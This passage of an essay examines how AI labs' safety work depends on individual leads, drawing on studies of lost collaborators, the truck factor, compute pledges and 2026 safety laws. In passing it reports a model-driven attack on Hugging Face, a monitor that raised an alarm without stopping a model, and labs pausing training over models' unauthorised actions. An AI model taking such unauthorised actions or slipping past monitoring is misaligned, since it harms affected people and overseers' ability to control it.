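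Jaravel and colleagues call what these inventors lost "team-specific capital", skills and experience useful only within a particular collaboration. Their results suggest that it builds up over several joint projects instead of depending on how well two people suit each other at the start. If so, an equally able replacement would still need years to become as useful to the team. Inventors also lost more when the dead partner had been the higher earner. They had no significant loss when the partner had been in a lower quarter of the earnings distribution than their own, so seniority seems to matter as well as familiarity.

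Jaravel and colleagues report that the economist Fabian Waldinger used the Nazi dismissals of scientists to estimate the effect of losing a co-author. He found that losing one of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

### Colleagues, students and newcomers

These losses don't seem to spread to every coworker. Jaravel and colleagues also looked at inventors who had the same employer as an inventor who died but had never shared a patent with them. They found no harm to this group, and even a small increase in its patents, perhaps because the death left more resources or chances of promotion for others.

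The effect of losing a colleague is hard to measure because good scientists tend to gather in good departments. Professors and students there may all succeed because they share a better laboratory, not because they help one another. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing scientists, most of them Jewish, from German universities. The dismissals were not a response to declining departments, so they allow a fairer test. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found that those who stayed did not become less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones.

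Doctoral students did suffer when their departments lost professors. About 18 percent of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, according to Times Higher Education. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals to estimate how much a department's professors affect its students. Raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between departments, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish a dissertation in a top journal. The students of highly cited professors were hurt most. Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers depend on their own department because, unlike established professors, they don't yet belong to a professional network outside it.

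A department can lose a great deal when professors leave, even if those who remain are as productive as before, because it loses the work of those who left. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that losing a tenth of a department's scientific talent lowered its productivity by 0.21 standard deviations in the short run. Losing a tenth of its buildings and equipment to wartime bombing lowered it by only 0.05 standard deviations.

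Some researchers gained when a scientist in their field died. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined 452 such deaths and 3,076 narrow research topics in which the scientists had been active, with matched topics as controls. Papers by the scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. After five years, the increase offset the collaborators' decline.

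Most of the newcomers had worked on other subjects. They addressed the field's main questions but cited newer research and relied less on the star's own papers, and an unusually large share of their work became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. The stars had not openly kept them out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a federal grant panel and only three had edited a journal. The newcomers moved their effort from other topics to the dead scientist's and published no more in total than before, so science as a whole did not produce more papers.

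### Whether stars perform as well elsewhere

Financial analysts change employers often enough for researchers to study how a move affects their performance. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) followed star securities analysts. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda used investment bank records from 1988 to 1996. Overall, stars who changed firms performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for those who moved alone or joined a weaker firm, and lasted two years for those who moved between equally capable firms. Stars who joined a better firm or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

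Groysberg (2011) concluded that the organisation often makes the individual successful, rather than the other way round. The results suggest that part of a star's performance came from the old firm or team. But the analysts chose to move, and they may have received their best offers after an unusually good year, in which case their performance would have declined somewhat even if they had stayed. Those who could bring a whole team may also have been stronger analysts, or had better offers, than those who moved alone.

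Bankruptcies partly avoid this problem, because inventors do not choose when their employer fails. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that US inventors who relied on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. But inventors still chose whether to stay together, so the teams that did may have been better to begin with.

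### The truck factor

The studies of deaths measure losses after the event. Software engineers try to estimate in advance how much a project depends on a few people. One measure is the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would leave most of a project without anyone who knows it well. The name comes from imagining that those people are hit by a truck.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, proposed a way to calculate it from a project's records. Their program lists the current source files, leaving out code from other projects, and merges accounts that belong to the same developer. It then goes through the history of each file to see who created it and who changed it. From this it gives every developer an authorship score for the file:

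score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer made, and AC is the number made by other people. A developer counts as an author if the score is at least 3.293 and above 75 percent of the highest score for that file.

Suppose one developer created a file and changed it ten times, while a colleague changed it five times. The creator scores 5.46 and the colleague 3.34. The colleague has 61 percent of the creator's score and doesn't count as an author, despite making a third of the changes.

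The program next checks whether at least half of the files still have an author. If they do, it removes the developer who is an author of the most files, adds one to the truck factor, and checks again. Otherwise, it stops.

The same procedure works for a hypothetical safety team with five projects, using a manager's judgement of who could continue each project instead of the authorship scores. Ana leads the team, and Ben, Chloe and Dev work for her.

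| Project | Who could continue it | After Ana leaves | After Ben also leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critics | Ana, Ben | Ben | Nobody |
| Interpretability | Ana, Chloe | Chloe | Chloe |
| Debate | Ana | Nobody | Nobody |
| Sabotage tests | Ana | Nobody | Nobody |
| Monitoring | Ben, Dev | Ben, Dev | Dev |
| Projects covered | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Ana knows four projects, so the procedure removes her first. Three of the five projects, or 60 percent, still have someone who could continue them. Ben now knows the most projects, and removing him leaves only 40 percent covered, so the procedure stops with a truck factor of 2. If Chloe had already left, losing Ana alone would have reduced coverage to 40 percent, for a truck factor of 1. A junior researcher's departure can therefore make a team more dependent on its lead, even though the lead's job hasn't changed.

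Avelino and colleagues applied their program to 133 popular open-source projects. The truck factor was 1 in 34 percent of them and 2 in another 31 percent. Linux had the highest, 57, even though the count excluded code for individual hardware devices.

They also asked the developers whether the results were right. In 84 percent of the projects with a clear answer, developers at least partly agreed that the program had found the main authors. But in only 53 percent did they at least partly agree that losing those people would cause trouble. Many thought someone else would take over. This had already happened at Homebrew-Cask, a tool for installing Mac software, where a developer credited good documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers. A developer on IPython, a programming tool, pointed out that its main authors were paid, so the project could hire replacements.

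By contrast, PocketHub, an Android app for using the code-hosting site GitHub, became almost inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it. One GitHub employee had authored 78 percent of its files. The truck factor correctly showed that PocketHub depended on one person, but GitHub's decision removed both that person and the company's support for their work.

The number also depends on what the program counts. The truck factor of Homebrew, the larger project that included Homebrew-Cask, fell from 250 to 2 when the researchers excluded thousands of short installation recipes. The program treats all remaining files as equally important, and it can name someone who wrote a lot of code years ago but no longer works on it. According to *Knowledge Islands* (2024), it still performed best in a comparison with two other methods. A developer who submits AI-written code may not know it as well as someone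 who wrote it by hand, a newer problem that *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines.

### What carries over to AI labs

The inventors Jaravel and colleagues studied are probably the closest comparison, because many worked in companies and invented in small teams. A safety researcher who has worked closely with a lead for years is likely to lose joint work in a similar way if the lead leaves. Researchers elsewhere in the lab may hardly notice. Junior staff who depend on the lead for training may lose more, as the doctoral students in Waldinger's study did, though a lab that hires experienced researchers would have fewer such staff.

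The measured losses are too small and too slow to explain why a whole team would close. Collaborators typically lost 5 to 20 percent of their output, and the decline took years to develop. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness within days of their leads announcing they were leaving. The remaining researchers can't have run out of ideas in that time, so the company must have chosen to close the teams.

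The studies offer little evidence about why a company makes such decisions, because the survivors were more independent than a lab's staff. Most of the medical scientists in the 2008 study had held a major federal grant of their own, and no single employer could have ended all their research. A safety team depends on one company for its resources, so the lead's ability to argue for them could matter much more than a star's connections did in medicine. A truck factor would not measure this either. If only Ana can persuade the executives to provide compute, all five of her team's projects could stop when she leaves, even though three still have someone who knows the work.

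Newcomers are also less likely to replace the lost research if it depends on compute. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin expected insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive equipment, because whoever controls the equipment can decide who uses it. They found similar results for medical topics that relied heavily on large clinical trials, but had too few such topics to be confident. They also left open whether their findings apply to research in companies.

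Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to enter a departed leader's field. Life scientists could enter a prominent scientist's field after that scientist died because they could read the earlier papers and get their own funding. Outsiders can likewise build on published safety methods, but not on unpublished research on a lab's private models. The 2019 study also measured gains to the field, not to the dead scientist's employer.

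A lead who resigns can still advise former colleagues and continue the work elsewhere, so the old team and the field may lose less knowledge than if the lead had died. But the lead can also recruit those colleagues, which would increase the old team's loss. The results for analysts and inventors suggest that a lead and colleagues who move together would do better in their new jobs than the lead would alone.

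The academic percentages are hard to test on safety teams because the teams are so small. For a team that publishes ten papers a year, an 8 percent decline is less than one paper, and a change in the company's publication policy could easily hide it. A lab could use internal records of experiments, compute and staff to compare a team that lost its lead with similar teams that kept theirs. But it would have few teams to choose from, and OpenAI has often reorganised several at once, so even the lab would struggle to find a good match.

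## Ways to make safety work depend less on one person

A lab can raise a safety team's truck factor by having at least two people work on every project. If the lead leaves, this preserves the team's knowledge but not the lead's influence with executives, which seems to have mattered more at OpenAI. Other arrangements try to replace that influence with budgets, written rules or laws, or move the research out of the labs.

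### Co-leads and deputies

A second lead can keep a team going after the first one leaves, if the two don't leave for the same reason. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If the same dispute with management would drive out both, the chance could be close to 20 percent, and the second lead would add almost no protection.

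Superalignment's two leads, Sutskever and Leike, resigned within a couple of days of each other (Fortune, 2024). But having two leads had kept the team going for some months after Sutskever stopped coming to work, though Leike couldn't make up for the loss of Sutskever's standing with executives.

A deputy has even less standing. Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work of Preparedness under Candela but did not succeed Candela. According to Obsolete, Patwardhan had graduated from Harvard only four years before becoming the team's day-to-day manager. Perhaps Patwardhan was too junior to lead the team or didn't want to, but a deputy can only succeed a lead if the company intends to have another lead.

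Anthropic's Alignment Science team is a more encouraging case because its work on automated researchers continued after Hubinger became its lead. But there was no public dispute over the change, and the company still wanted the research.

### Compute budgets that outsiders can check

With a fixed compute budget, a safety lead would not have to win the argument for computing resources again every quarter. OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge did not provide that security, partly because it was unclear what the pledge required. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took it to mean 20 percent of all the company's computing resources.

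A pledge that outsiders could check would give an amount in fixed units, a schedule, and a rule for what counts. For example, a lab might promise 80 million hours on a particular chip over four years, at 5 million a quarter. If the team received only 1 million in the first quarter, an auditor could report the shortfall after three months. The lab would not have to publish its total compute, which competitors would like to know.

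Deciding what counts as safety work is harder than measuring it. A company could spend its entire "safety" budget on monitoring its own agents and nothing on long-term research. Training models with human feedback began as alignment research and later became product work. A useful pledge would therefore need a separate budget line for research that no current product requires.

No frontier lab appears to have published an audited budget of this kind. Even a well-designed budget may leave one team with chips it can't use well while another is short of them. An auditor can only reveal a broken promise, so someone with power over the company still has to care that it was broken.

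### One owner or many

OpenAI has argued since 2024, with good reason, that safety work belongs close to the people who build the models. The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment, long before any release, so a separate team that examined finished models would have been too late. The people who trained a model also know the most about how to change it. And if many teams share the work, only a small part of it is lost when one person leaves.

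Critics object that a safety team inside a research department has less power to block a product. They also worry that nobody will combine the different teams' results, so the company could misjudge the model even if each team does careful work. It is also hard to hold anyone to account afterwards, as the release of Astra showed.

The record doesn't settle the dispute. Dedicated heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, but shared responsibility can also be slow. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a second failure soon after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with such alarms already applied.

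A lab could spread safety testing across many teams and make one executive accountable for it. That executive would sign a statement that the results, taken together, justified a release. Jain's position at OpenAI resembles this, but Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems, and the Safety Advisory Group, which has a rotating chair, can only advise.

Having a single owner brings back some dependence on one person. Mądry's influence at OpenAI, for example, seems to have been partly personal. The company could reduce this problem by giving whoever holds the post the formal power to delay a launch until the board overrules the decision. A successor would then have that power from the first day.

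A board can also provide some continuity. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, according to 华尔街见闻. The committee has final approval over safety decisions, which is more formal power than any of the company's safety leads has had, but its members see only what the staff send them.

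### Published frameworks

If a company has a published framework, a new head of safety shouldn't have to persuade it again that certain tests are necessary. OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability removed that need for Astra. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Jasper Jackson wrote in the newsletter Transformer that this looked like a good decision, but argued that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it.

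These frameworks are weak because the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

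Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company also argued that tests had not produced evidence of danger clear enough to persuade others to act, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. These are serious arguments. If one careful lab stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company.

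Dario Amodei was still chief executive, and Kaplan still oversaw the policy, a job he had taken on in 2024. Sharma had left the safeguards research team earlier that month, but no public evidence connects his exit to the revision. A lab can therefore withdraw a central safety commitment even when the leaders who made it stay.

Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that later in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Those decisions depended on the judgement of the executives at the time, and a written commitment should reduce that dependence.

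### What the law requires

A law can make a company follow its own framework, or at least explain any changes to it. The three most relevant texts are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties under the AI Act |
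| Governance | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance | Much the same | Written framework, with oversight by the company's management bodies |
| Named responsibility | No particular post | Senior staff, in the bill of June 2025 | Defined responsibilities at every level of the company |
| Resources | No requirement | No requirement | Staff, money, information and compute for those responsible |
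| Research agenda | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the company chooses those practices and can make one person accountable or several.

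A company may also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of its framework under this law, Anthropic could still have removed it but would have had to explain why, which it did anyway.

SB 53 may do more to reduce dependence on leads by protecting whistleblowers. The law bars companies from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly inform their directors about the reports. A junior researcher can then get a warning to the board even if no lead is willing to deliver it. The protection doesn't cover giving documents to a journalist.

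In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a less strict version that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A new state office will oversee companies, which will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

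The EU code covers the subjects of this dispute in the most detail. Companies that sign it agree to define who oversees their models' severe risks, who manages those risks, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is adequate. Their management bodies must ensure that these people have appropriate resources, including compute. Signatories also commit to a healthy "risk culture", in which staff can raise concerns without punishment. Companies may decline to sign and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for such models with fines since August 2026.

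Even the EU code protects the work of managing a model's risks rather than a research programme. If OpenAI closed a team like Superalignment today, it would not break SB 53 as long as it continued the procedures in its framework. European regulators could ask whether the remaining staff had enough compute to assess and reduce the risks of OpenAI's models, but they would find it much harder to argue that the company had to fund four years of research on systems that did not exist yet. The law can therefore help work like Preparedness continue when its head changes, but a research agenda still depends on the company choosing to support it.

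### Robinson's case for redundancy

In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (*The Atlantic*, 3 October 2026), David Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. He accepted that OpenAI had done well by trial and error, but argued that the method produces periodic failures that get bigger as the systems become more powerful. The News International reports that he asked readers to imagine autonomous agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals. Strengthening the safeguards after such an attack would not help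 the patients it had already harmed.

Robinson wanted labs to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Redundancy means having several safeguards that can each prevent an accident, so one person's mistake is not enough to cause it. A lab that relies on one lead to notice a danger and persuade the executives has no such redundancy.

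Safeguards also need to be unlikely to fail at the same time, just as co-leads need to be unlikely to leave together. If a launch deadline rushes the people who test a model, write its safety report and set up its monitoring, all of them may make mistakes in the same week. A company may gain little from adding a committee or a second reviewer if everyone is working to the same deadline, which is why Robinson's complaint about culture matters for the design of a safety organisation.

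He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and he did not blame individuals. But according to 华尔街见闻, in three and a half years he had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. He proposed that labs borrow that expertise. He also wanted a new science that could ensure models act safely when nobody is watching, developed before anyone built much more powerful systems. He believed the pressure for this had to come from outside OpenAI, because the staff were too rushed to consider major changes.

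OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. According to Constantin, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which supports its claim about holding back models. More monitoring adds protection, but the reply is less convincing on culture because OpenAI did not answer the charge that its staff lack experience running dangerous systems and have too little time to plan.

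Engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how advanced AI models do, so a lab can't simply copy a nuclear plant's safety systems. Robinson recognises this in calling for new science, but that would mean waiting for the science. A lab that waited alone would face the objection Anthropic raised when it dropped its commitment to pause.

### Research outside the labs

A lab can't close a team it doesn't employ, which is the main attraction of organisations such as METR, Brundage's institute AVERI, and LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is trying to build AI that is safe by design and won't scheme against its users. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to this work in the autumn of 2026, and Bengio has said there is a plan to secure billions more.

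These organisations do not work to a lab's launch schedule, but they can depend just as much on individuals. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists in AI, and governments might have been less generous to another founder. Public bodies can lose leads too. In October 2026, The News International described Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Government or donor funding can also end. Still, a research agenda has a better chance of surviving when the field has several independent employers.

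Outside groups have less access to the most capable models. This matters less for research on published methods than for efforts to change how a lab trains its next model.

### Whether safety staff should leave

Bengio thinks more of the labs' safety staff should accept that loss of access. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter of 8 October to researchers who had trained under him or on his work, he called on those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He wrote that he had once minimised warnings about AI because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless.

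He argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect governments to regulate in time. He also rejects the claim that an American company must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's belief that it must build it before its less responsible rivals. He thinks no company or country is prepared to build it safely.

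Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay at a lab, above all its information and resources. He also had an interest in persuading people to leave, since he told readers that LawZero needed people like them. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but people can leave the labs without joining LawZero. Benton, for example, had left Anthropic's safety team for METR a few weeks earlier, to work on holding companies to account instead of building a safer alternative.

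Some of those who stay are hardly more optimistic than Bengio. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on training models, and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, but stayed in his job and wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

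Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also responded. According to Nolan, he wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He and Hubinger wrote a month before Bengio's letter, so neither was answering it.

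The more practical reason to stay is that some work, such as helping to write the document that sets out how a model should behave, can only be done from inside a lab. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving a charitable funder to help design that document for Anthropic's model Claude, along with the model's character.

Coxon described a weaker motive to *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes. Colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. If that is why people stay, the company gets skilled staff, but staying doesn't give anyone much influence over its direction.

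The disagreement depends largely on whether safety staff can change what a lab does. The Superalignment case supports Bengio, because even a co-founder and a respected head of alignment could not secure the compute their company had announced. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra supports those who stay, because someone had to design and run the tests the model failed. The same person might reasonably leave a team the company ignores but stay on one whose results can stop a release.

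The effect of resignations also depends on who leaves. A lab loses some of its ability to build its next model when people who train models, like Coxon, resign. If safety researchers resign instead, the lab can keep training models but has fewer people to test them and fewer candidates to replace the next lead who leaves. Bengio's call could therefore make the remaining safety work more dependent on individuals, unless enough of the people building the models left too.
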